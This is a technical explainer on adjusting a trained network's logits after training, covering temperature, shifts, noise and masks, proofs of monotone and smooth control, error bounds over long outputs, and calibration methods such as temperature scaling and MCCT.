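# Controlling a trained neural network at its outputs without retraining: mechanisms, guarantees and limits

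## What does it mean to control a trained network without retraining it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections on examples. Many networks end by producing a raw score for each possible answer and using a fixed formula to turn the scores into probabilities. Whoever runs the network can change the scores before the formula is applied. This leaves the weights unchanged, but it can make the answers less confident, tilt them towards one class, deliberately make them worse, or remove certain outputs.

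Engineers call such an adjustment "post-hoc" because they make it after training, and "inference-time" because it runs while the network processes a new input. The terms overlap but are not quite the same. For example, an engineer may choose a setting once, after training, by checking it against labelled examples. The serving software (the program that feeds inputs to the network and returns its answers) then applies that setting to every later request. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text-generation methods, divides the field into training-stage and inference-stage methods.

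### From an input to probabilities

Suppose an image classifier has three possible answers: cat, dog and rabbit. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, each layer of the network transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer yields three scores, say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. These raw scores are the logits. They have no unit and no fixed range, and they can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

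pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of output i and pᵢ its probability. Here the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The output probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logits (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0), because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. A gap of 1 between two logits means that one output is about 2.718 times as likely as the other, whatever the remaining logits are. The logarithms of the probabilities therefore work as well as the logits, since they differ from the logits by the same constant for every output.

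A segmentation model does this for every pixel. It labels each part of a picture as, for example, road, car or person, so it produces a full set of logits at each pixel and makes 262,144 separate decisions for a picture 512 pixels on each side. Real label sets are much longer. ADE20K, a collection of street, indoor and other scenes that researchers often use for this task, has 150 categories.

A language model chooses among tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) write one step as a function that takes all the text so far and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An adjustment to the logits can therefore act hundreds of times in a single answer. Unlike the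 image classifier's output, a token changed at one step becomes part of the input to every later step.

In all three cases the software still has to use the probabilities to choose an output. It can take the most probable one (greedy selection) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Some adjustments matter only for sampling.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution*, give a compact notation for where the adjustment goes. They split the network into a feature extractor f₁, which maps the input to logits, and a function f₂, which maps logits to the final output. The base model, meaning the network with no adjustment, is f₂ ∘ f₁: first f₁, then f₂. The adjusted network is

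f = f₂ ∘ Λ ∘ f₁

where the control function Λ takes in the logits and returns new ones. In the examples here f₂ is the softmax.

Nothing inside f₁ changes, which limits what Λ can do. If the photograph with logits (2, 1, 0) shows a rabbit in poor light, raising the rabbit logit enough corrects the answer. But applying the same increase to every photograph will also mislabel some cats as rabbits. A control function can do better only if it uses more information about the input or the answer, such as a second network's score.

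### Four operations on the logits

Almost everything engineers do with Λ combines four basic operations. Each has a control strength, a number the operator sets to choose the size of the adjustment.

Rescaling divides all logits by one number, the temperature. At temperature 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0), and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order stays the same, but the distribution is flatter. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely output. Temperature does not affect greedy selection, because the highest logit remains the highest.

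A shift adds a chosen amount to some of the logits. Adding 2 to the third of the logits (2, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 2) and probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, so the third output is now as likely as the first. The first is still 2.718 times as likely as the second, because the shift did not change the difference between their logits. An and colleagues add a constant at each step to the logits of tokens that are typical of a desired style. The amount can also vary between outputs in proportion to a score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which adds w·r to each output's log-probability, where r is the output's score and w is a weight. This multiplies each output's base probability by exp(w·r), and the softmax rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. With w = 2 and scores (0, 0, 1), it reproduces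 the example above.

Logit noise adds an independent random amount to each logit, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 1 and the three draws are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1.2, 1.5, 0.1). The probabilities become 0.373, 0.503 and 0.124, so the second output now leads. Whether the noise changes the top answer depends heavily on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit before noise is added. At σ = 1, the second logit overtakes the first in about 24% of draws with the margin of 1 in this example, and in fewer than 2% with a margin of 3.

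A mask sets a logit to minus infinity, so that its exponential is zero. Masking the third output leaves probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0. The operator may name the forbidden outputs in advance or let a threshold select them. One common threshold, top_p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a given share. With a share of 0.9, it would mask the third output here, since the first two account for 0.910. Another, top_k, keeps the k highest logits and masks the rest.

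A very large negative shift has almost the same effect as a mask. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* documents a setting, logit_bias, that adds a value between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. A value of −100 should effectively ban a token. In the example, it would leave the third output with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is not zero but is too small to matter in practice.

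An operator can combine these operations, but their order affects the result. If the operator first adds 2 to the third logit and then divides by a temperature of 2, the third output has a probability of 0.384. In the reverse order, its probability is 0.629, because the division no longer halves the shift. Two services with the same advertised settings can therefore behave differently if they apply the operations in different orders.

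vLLM, a program for running language models, separates adjustments that never change which token has the highest logit from those that might. Under greedy selection, which always picks that token, the software can in principle skip the first kind, such as a mask on the least likely tokens. A mask that forces an answer to stop by blocking everything except the end-of-text token may remove the top token, so it has to run every time. Rescaling the logits leaves the top token in place, but shifts and noise can change it.

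### How far an adjustment moves the model

Comparing adjustments requires measuring how far each one moves the probabilities from those of the base model. Two measures recur in this literature.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no output in common. It also determines how accurately someone could guess from a single output whether the base model or the adjusted one produced it. The shift in the example produces a distance of 0.332, so if both models are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser is right about 67% of the time.

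KL divergence averages a ratio. For each output, take the logarithm of its adjusted probability divided by its base probability, then average over outputs drawn from the adjusted model:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

with p the adjusted distribution and q the base. It measures how strongly, on average, one output from the adjusted model counts as evidence that it did not come from the base model. It is zero when the two agree and has no upper limit.

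| Operation | Adjusted logits | Probabilities | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling, temperature 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.159 |
| Shift, +2 on third | 2, 1, 2 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.332 |
| Logit noise, the draw above | 1.2, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.373, 0.503, 0.124 | 0.187 | 0.292 |
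| Mask on third | 2, 1, −∞ | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 0.094 | 0.090 |

KL divergence and total variation can rank the same changes differently. The mask moves the model further than the rescaling does by KL divergence, but less far by total variation. KL divergence also depends on which model's outputs it is averaged over. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead of the adjusted model's makes the mask's divergence infinite, because the base model sometimes produces an output that the adjusted model never can. Neither is a measure of harm, since the noise draw replaces the top answer with another, yet scores lower on both than the shift, which only creates a tie.

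### Other places to intervene

Engineers can also change a network's behaviour before the logits exist. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on new examples. It needs access to those weights, suitable data and computing time, and it can degrade performance on unrelated tasks, according to *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026). Prompting changes only the input and needs only permission to send text, which may be why it remains, according to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), the dominant way to steer language models. But its effect is indirect, and An and colleagues point out that a model can appear to follow an instruction while its text lacks the requested property. Activation steering, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) defines it, intervenes on the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between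 layers) while it runs, without updating its parameters. It requires access to the internals and a choice of layer that depends on the architecture, and it can damage fluency or reasoning. Adjusting the logits requires only the final scores and a place in the software to change them. These approaches can be combined. *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, for example, uses contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of logits, to control the strength of a prompt with a single number.

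### Who holds the control, and why they want it

Wang and colleagues describe two uses for this kind of control. A model's owner may want to offer it at several levels of quality, with weaker answers for free users and full quality for those who pay. A user may want the model to favour some outputs. For example, one driver might ask a driver-assistance system to highlight vehicles, and another to highlight pedestrians. The same weights can serve both purposes, with logit noise for the owner and a shift for the user.

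Often a third party, a company that runs someone else's model as a service, sits between them and has access to the logits at every step. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents an interface in Dynamo, its serving software, that gives an operator's own code the tokens so far and the next-token logits and lets the code modify them before the next token is chosen.

Customers of the large hosted models have much less control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. It does not list logit_bias among the settings to remove, but OpenAI warns elsewhere that support for individual settings varies by model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and with Claude Opus 5 Anthropic returns an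 error for any value other than the default. Moonshot AI also fixes temperature and top_p for its kimi-k2.6 model. Customers of these services have to rely mainly on prompts to change a model's behaviour. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines can use all four operations.

The appeal for whoever holds the control is largely economic. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that one training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took the equivalent of 355 years on a single graphics processor and cost $4.6 million. Fine-tuning costs far less, but every fine-tuned version is another model to store, test and update. A control function adds little computation when it consists of one addition or division per logit, and a new setting takes effect on the next request. Setting the temperature to 1 and the shift and σ to 0, with no mask, restores the base model exactly, whereas undoing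 a fine-tune normally requires a saved copy of the old weights.

An owner who sells different tiers of quality needs finer control than an on/off switch. Quality has to fall whenever σ rises, and a small rise in σ must not make it collapse.

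## What can be proved about adjusting a network's output scores?

Wang and colleagues write these two demands as inequalities. Let M(ε) be the network's performance, such as its accuracy, at control strength ε. Control is monotone if a stronger setting never gives a better result:

M(a) ≤ M(b) whenever a ≥ b ≥ 0

It is smooth if nearby settings give nearby results:

|M(a) − M(b)| < Δ(δ) whenever |a − b| ≤ δ

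Here Δ(δ) is a small number that depends on δ. The second condition is informative only if Δ(δ) shrinks towards zero as δ does. In the most convenient case, there is a fixed constant L such that results never differ by more than L times the difference in settings.

For a user who wants to favour one class, Wang and colleagues instead require that a second measure, such as accuracy on pedestrians, never falls as the strength rises, and that overall performance stays within a fixed tolerance. In both cases, monotone means that increasing the strength never moves the chosen quantity in the wrong direction.

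Neither property implies the other. A switch that halves accuracy at ε = 1 is monotone but not smooth, while a control that makes accuracy drift gently up and down is smooth but not monotone. Together the properties exclude bad controls, but they don't guarantee a useful one, because a control with no effect has both.

These are requirements that Wang and colleagues impose, so someone must still prove, for each method and a named quantity, that the method meets them. Their own theorems on logit noise concern the chance that logits keep their order, which is different from M. For shifts and rescaling, short proofs exist.

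### Why a shift moves the average score steadily

Take an exponential tilt of strength λ, which adds λsᵢ to the logit of an output with score sᵢ. If qᵢ is the output's base probability, its adjusted probability is

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λsᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ qⱼ exp(λsⱼ)

The quantity to control is the expected score m = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ, the average score of outputs drawn at that setting. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ brings down a factor sⱼ in each term:

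d(log Z)/dλ = Σⱼ qⱼ sⱼ exp(λsⱼ) / Z = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ = m

Now log pᵢ = log qᵢ + λsᵢ − log Z, so log pᵢ changes at the rate sᵢ − m, and pᵢ itself changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dλ = pᵢ(sᵢ − m)

Outputs that score above the current average gain probability, and those below it lose some. Multiplying by sᵢ and summing over all outputs gives the rate for the expected score:

dm/dλ = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ(sᵢ − m) = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ² − m² = Var(s)

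A variance cannot be negative, so the expected score never falls as λ rises, and the monotone condition holds. The expected score stays constant only if every possible output has the same score.

Proving smoothness requires an upper limit on the variance of the scores. The variance is their average squared distance from the mean, and measuring from any other point, such as the midpoint of the range, cannot make this average smaller. No score is further from the midpoint than half the range, so the variance is at most (range)²/4. For scores between 0 and 1, raising λ by 0.1 therefore changes the expected score by at most 0.025, whatever the network, the input or the number of outputs.

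In the running example, with logits (2, 1, 0) and scores (0, 0, 1), the expected score is simply the third output's probability.

| λ | Probability of third output | Rate of increase per unit of λ | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.167 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.244 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.132 | 1.613 |

The rate here is p(1 − p), which peaks at exactly 0.25 when p is one half, at a λ of about 2.31, so the limit of (range)²/4 cannot be lowered. By the same algebra, the KL divergence grows with λ at a rate of λ times the variance. At strength λ, raising the expected score by a further 0.01 therefore adds about 0.01λ to the divergence.

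Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that the exponential tilt is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that raises the expected score at a step to a chosen target. If the base model falls short of the target, exactly one positive λ meets it, because the expected score strictly increases with λ. An operator can therefore choose the target and solve for λ. In the example, giving the third output a probability of 0.5 requires λ = 2.31.

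The guarantee covers only the average score. An individual output's probability can rise and then fall as λ increases, because it rises only until the average score overtakes the output's own score. With the scores changed to (0, 0.5, 1), for example, the second output's probability rises from 0.245 at λ = 0 to 0.333 at λ = 2, where all three logits are equal, and falls back to 0.245 at λ = 4.

Greedy selection keeps the monotone half of the result and loses the smooth half. Suppose output i wins at strength λ₁ and output j wins at a higher strength λ₂. Then

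zᵢ + λ₁sᵢ ≥ zⱼ + λ₁sⱼ and zⱼ + λ₂sⱼ ≥ zᵢ + λ₂sᵢ

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(sⱼ − sᵢ) ≥ 0, so the output selected at the larger λ scores at least as high as the one selected at the smaller λ. But the selected output changes in jumps. With scores (0, 0, 1), greedy selection returns the first output at every λ below 2 and the third at every λ above 2.

### Rescaling as a shift by the logit itself

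Dividing the logits z by a positive temperature τ multiplies them by β = 1/τ. Since βz = z + (β − 1)z, rescaling is a shift in which each output's score is its own logit. The top choice never changes because multiplying by a positive number preserves order.

What rescaling does change is how spread out the probabilities are. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. Since log pᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z, with Z now the sum of exp(βzⱼ), the entropy equals log Z − βz̄, where z̄ is the average logit under the adjusted probabilities. By the derivation above, log Z changes with β at the rate z̄, and z̄ changes at the rate Var(z). The two z̄ terms cancel:

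dH/dβ = z̄ − z̄ − β Var(z) = −β Var(z)

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove the result in this form in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. As temperature changes, entropy changes at the rate Var(z)/τ³, so it rises with temperature unless all the logits are equal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives this temperature version for the softmax that a language model uses internally to weigh earlier tokens. For the logits (2, 1, 0), entropy is 0.441 at temperature 0.5, 0.832 at 1 and 1.020 at 2, and it approaches 1.099, the logarithm of 3, as the temperature grows.

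The result also holds for most other reasonable measures of uncertainty, because they respect an ordering called majorisation. Mattei and Loureiro point to an older and stronger theorem that uses this ordering: for any k, the combined probability of the k most likely outputs never rises with temperature. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the top output from 0.665 to 0.506 and that of the top two together from 0.910 to 0.814.

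No single constant L bounds how fast entropy changes with temperature for every input, unless the operator keeps the temperature above a fixed positive value. For example, if there are two outputs whose logits differ by 0.01, they are almost equally likely at temperature 1, and a small change in temperature has almost no effect. At temperature 0.005, entropy changes at a rate of 84 per unit of temperature.

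All of this holds for one input at a time, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that it can fail for the average class probabilities across many inputs. Suppose a two-class model favours class A by a margin of 4 on one photograph and class B by a margin of 1 on another. At temperature 0.25 the average probability of class A is 0.509. At temperature 1 it is 0.625, because the prediction for the second photograph has moved much further towards an even split. Raising the temperature has made each prediction more uncertain but the average probabilities less even.

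A linear rule makes each new logit a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any linear rule that preserves the top choice for every possible set of logits gives the same probabilities as some temperature. For example, if a fixed shift adds more to output i than to output j, it reverses their order whenever j is ahead of i by less than the difference. Correcting a network's preference between classes therefore means either accepting that some answers will change or using a nonlinear rule.

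### What happens when the scores are slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the operator applies exactly the intended shift. But the scores usually come from another model, which makes errors, so we now ask how much damage a small error can do at one step.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that no probability can change by more than half the largest change to any logit. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and at least one had reported 1/4. The constant 1/4 is correct when only one logit changes, as in the table above. But if two outputs are equally likely and one logit rises while the other falls by the same amount, the gap between the two logits changes twice as fast, and so do the probabilities. At temperature τ the constant becomes 1/(2τ), so lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more sensitive to errors in the logits.

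An operator may care about a whole group of outputs, such as every token that would begin an unsafe reply, so a limit on single outputs is not quite enough. A limit based on the odds covers any group.

Suppose every logit is off by at most δ. Each error multiplies that output's weight (its probability before the softmax normalizes) by a factor between exp(−δ) and exp(δ). In the worst case, the errors raise the weight of every output in a group by exp(δ) and lower the weight of every other output by the same factor. The group's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) then grow by a factor of exp(2δ), so the log-odds grow by 2δ.

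A group with log-odds x has probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This curve is symmetric and steepest at x = 0, so a move of 2δ changes the probability most when it runs from −δ to δ. The change is then

1/(1 + exp(−δ)) − 1/(1 + exp(δ)) = (exp(δ) − 1)/(exp(δ) + 1) = tanh(δ/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The argument applies to every group of outputs, so tanh(δ/2) also limits the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the actual one. The limit is 0.245 at δ = 0.5 and 0.462 at δ = 1. For small δ it is close to δ/2, in line with Nair's constant, and it never exceeds 1.

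Einbinder and colleagues prove the sharp form of this limit for a shift by an estimated score. If the estimate is off by at most η, the logits are off by at most |λ|η, and the distance is at most tanh(|λ|η/2). If a group of outputs has a combined intended probability of 1/(1 + exp(|λ|η)), some pattern of errors reaches the limit exactly. With only a few outputs, there may be no such group, which makes the worst case a little lower. In the example with λ = 2 and η = 0.25, the worst case is 0.243 instead of 0.245.

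Strengthening the tilt amplifies errors in the score along with the score itself. In their experiments, Einbinder and colleagues ran a method based on this kind of tilt at strengths from 0.2 to 10. By the formula, an error of 0.1 in the score can shift the distribution by up to 0.01 at strength 0.2 and by up to 0.462 at strength 10.

Errors common to all outputs cancel in the softmax, so a scoring model that overrates every output by 0.3 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but one that overrates only a few outputs makes those outputs too likely.

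### How errors grow with length

For a single output, the ratio of actual to intended probability is exp(εᵢ)/c, where εᵢ is the error on its logit and c is the average of exp(εⱼ) under the intended distribution. If every logit error lies between −δ and δ, then exp(εᵢ) and c both lie between exp(−δ) and exp(δ), so the ratio lies between exp(−2δ) and exp(2δ). A language model repeats the adjustment for every token, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability of a text of T tokens is therefore guaranteed only to be within a factor of exp(2δT) of the intended one.

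Total variation distance grows more slowly because it adds up across steps instead of multiplying. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the distance over a whole answer is at most the sum of the distances at its steps. Replacing one correct step with a faulty one changes the probability of any event by at most that step's distance, so replacing every step changes it by at most the sum. With an error of δ = 0.01 at every step, the two limits are as follows.

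| Number of tokens | Largest ratio of probabilities | Largest total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 0.500 |
| 500 | 22,026 | 1 |

By 500 tokens neither limit is of much use, and a distance of 1 excludes nothing at all.

These are upper bounds, and actual errors may partly cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues built a small example to test whether the growth actually occurs. A base model writes texts from the letters a, b and c, each equally likely at every position, and an operator wants only texts without a c. The ideal guide is the value function, which gives the expected final score of a text given what the model has written so far. Here that is the chance that the finished text will contain no c. If the operator multiplies the base probability of each possible next letter by the value of the text so far with that letter added, the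 model never writes c and chooses evenly between a and b.

Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. The model then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, which puts its distribution for a single letter 0.024 away from the intended one. Over 100 letters, the expected number of a's is 52.4 instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the distance is about 0.19. Over 10,000 letters, the distance is about 0.98, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it is close to its maximum. The sum of the single-letter distances grows faster and would reach 1 after 42 letters.

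Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the growth disappears if the estimates are consistent with one another, meaning that they are the exact value function for some other final score. In that case, the estimate before each token equals the average of the estimates after it. When the model's step-by-step probabilities are multiplied together, each intermediate estimate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels, leaving only the errors at the start and end of the text. The estimates in the three-letter example are not consistent, because the extra 10% depends on the latest letter and disappears one letter later. Training a scoring model to be accurate on average does not in itself make its estimates consistent.

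### What a shift can reach

Errors aside, an operator can change a network's logits to produce any output distribution that has the same set of possible outputs. A finite shift cannot change which outputs are possible, because it multiplies each probability by a positive number and rescales the result. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a one-line proof that every distribution within this restriction can be reached. Adding log(Q/P) to each logit turns a base distribution P into a target Q, because the exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm and P cancels.

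Suppose the operator wants to change the base probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The required shifts are −1.895, −0.202 and 2.051. If the target gives some output a probability of zero, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and the shift becomes a mask. An operator who can also use masks can therefore remove outputs but still cannot create any. Camargo is interested in auditing, where the same result means that an auditor may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether a preference comes from the weights or from a shift.

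The result extends to whole texts. Any distribution over complete answers can be broken down into next-token distributions, one for each possible beginning, and some shift of the scores produces each of them. To reweight complete answers by a final score, an operator can use Rohatgi and colleagues' formula, which adds the logarithm of the value function to each token's log-probability. If the value function is exact, the answers follow the target distribution exactly, however long they are.

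Changing the logits gives enough control, but it is hard to know which shift to apply. The formula log(Q/P) works only if someone can already write down Q, and the value function is an average over every possible way of finishing the text. One of the models that Rohatgi and colleagues used has about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ different answers of 32 tokens. Instead of computing the average, developers usually score the base model's completions of many partial texts and train a second network to predict the scores.

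That second network may be least reliable at the position that determines whether the output is correct. In another experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues used texts made of zeros and ones, divided into blocks. The last digit of each block was 0 if the sum of the others was even and 1 if it was odd. An answer counted as correct only if every block ended in 0, so the second-to-last digit decided whether a block succeeded. To evaluate that digit, the network has to work out whether a sum is even, which is known to be hard for networks to learn. To evaluate the last digit, it only has to read it. The trained networks learned to evaluate the last digit much sooner than the second-to-last. Until they learned both, the shift did not help the model choose the second-to-last digit, and a model that guesses that digit in every block completes eight blocks correctly about once in 256 attempts.

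Even a perfectly estimated score may not be what people want from the system. Let r be the quality they care about and s the score in the shift. Repeating the first derivation of this section for the expected value of r gives

dE[r]/dλ = Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ(sᵢ − m) = Cov(r, s)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so raising λ can reduce quality. With the scores (0, 0.5, 1) again, if only the second output is good, quality improves until λ reaches 2 and then declines, while the expected score keeps rising as the theorem guarantees. The theorem guarantees steady control only of the score s, and only at a single step. Over several steps, even temperature, the simplest control, can lose this steadiness. Mattei and Loureiro give a model of two-token texts in which raising the temperature at both tokens can lower the entropy of the whole text.

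## Can a classifier's confidence and preferences be corrected afterwards?

A classifier gives one answer per input, so the single-step results apply to it in full. Engineers use these results mainly to correct output probabilities that are too high or too low, and to raise the scores of rare classes that the network does not predict often enough.

### Fitting one temperature

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right. Among photographs labelled with confidence 0.8, for example, 80% of the labels should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort test inputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

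ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of inputs in bin m and n is the total. ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. It also doesn't measure accuracy. If 30% of the test photographs show cats, a network that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.3 has an ECE of zero.

The standard correction comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the networks of the time were much too confident. A 110-layer classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They traced part of the problem to the training loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples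 correctly, it can lower this loss further by becoming more confident about them. It carries that confidence over to new photographs, which it gets wrong more often.

In their remedy, the engineer runs the network on labelled examples held back from training and picks the temperature T that gives the lowest loss. With β = 1/T, the loss on one example with right class y is log Z − βz_y, and by the earlier derivation it changes with β at the rate z̄ − z_y. At the best temperature these rates sum to zero over the held-out set, so z̄, the mean logit under the network's probabilities, has the same average as z_y, the logit of the right class. The derivative of each rate with respect to β is Var(z), which is never negative, so the loss curve has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second.

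For example, suppose a two-class network always has a margin of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982, but is right on only 80% of held-out photographs. Fitting the temperature T to these photographs gives 4/T = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so T = 2.89 and the confidence drops to 0.8.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. But it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. Suppose photograph A has one competing class, with a logit 1 below the top class's, and photograph B has ten, each with a logit 3.5 below. At temperature 1, B has the higher confidence, 0.768 compared with 0.731 for A. At temperature 2, A has the higher confidence, 0.622 compared with 0.365 for B. A clinic that sends the least certain scans to a doctor might therefore send different scans after calibration, even though every label is the same.

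On the CIFAR-100 classifier, temperature scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a general linear rule to the logits. It raised the ECE to 25.49%, probably because it had to fit about 10,000 weights to 5,000 held-out images. On a set of Reuters news articles, where the network was already well calibrated, temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

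### Maps that bend the logits but keep their order

A single temperature works well only if the network is overconfident in the same way at every margin. Suppose half the photographs have a margin of 4 and the network is right on 80% of them, while the other half have a margin of 2 and it is right on 75%. The first half needs a temperature of 2.89 and the second 1.82. The best single temperature, 2.52, gives confidences of 83.1% and 68.9%. This lowers the ECE from 15.6% to 4.6% but leaves the network overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

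Mattei and Loureiro proved that a linear rule that always preserves the top choice can do no more than temperature scaling. A better correction must therefore be nonlinear, and researchers usually also want it to preserve the whole order of the logits for each input. They call such a map "instance-wise monotonic". This differs from monotone control, which describes what happens as an operator raises the control strength.

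MCCT, the method in *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025), sorts the logits from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant, both specific to its rank, then returns the results to their original positions. The weights must be positive, and neither the weights nor the constants may decrease as rank rises. If the lower logit in the example is always 0, a weight of 0.144 and a constant of 0.811 for the top rank, with a constant of 0 for the bottom rank, give the correct confidences of 0.80 and 0.75.

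Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that these conditions preserve the order, but this is false when logits are negative. With weights of 1 and 3 and no constants, the logits (−2, −1) become (−2, −3), and the second output falls behind the first. The top answer still stays on top whenever its logit is positive, because a larger weight then moves it further ahead. An easy fix is to subtract each input's lowest logit from all its logits before applying the weights. This leaves the original probabilities unchanged and makes every logit zero or more, so the theorem holds. The published error figures are for the version without this fix.

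*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) instead applies one function f to every logit, whatever its rank or class. If f always increases, the logits keep their order. In the example, f would need to map 0 to 0, 2 to 1.099 and 4 to 1.386. But f is a small neural network, and an ordinary network's output can fall as its input rises.

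An older method, UMNN, prevents this by construction. Its network produces the slope of f, which the design forces to be positive, and the software adds up the slope numerically to get f, so f cannot fall whatever weights the fit produces. Zhao and colleagues replace this constraint with a penalty. During fitting, a second network tries to recover each logit from the output of f, and its average squared error at 100 reference points counts towards the loss. The penalty relies on the fact that a continuous function that can be undone exactly must either always rise or always fall, and one that always falls would reverse the rankings and fit badly. But the penalty only makes exact recovery more likely, and only at the points where it applies, so it gives no formal guarantee, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

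In return, their method is faster than UMNN. On CIFAR-100, it took 22.7 seconds to fit, compared with 80.2, and 75 milliseconds to adjust 10,000 predictions, compared with 373.

Both groups tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others on 11 combinations of network and dataset. Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with ten others. The table shows some of their ECE figures.

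| Study | Dataset and network | No correction | One temperature | Best older order-preserving map | New map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 18.48% | 2.38% | 1.48% | 1.28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 18.27% | 5.41% | 0.98% | 0.72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.86% | 3.72% | 0.67% | 1.79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.09% | 1.69% | 0.66% | 0.60% |
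| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 11.88% | 4.67% | 2.48% | 1.67% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 12.83% | 2.77% | 0.56% | 0.39% |

MCCT or a close variant had the lowest error in 7 of the 11 combinations. The improvement over a single temperature is large on ImageNet, but the improvement over earlier flexible maps is mostly a fraction of a percentage point.

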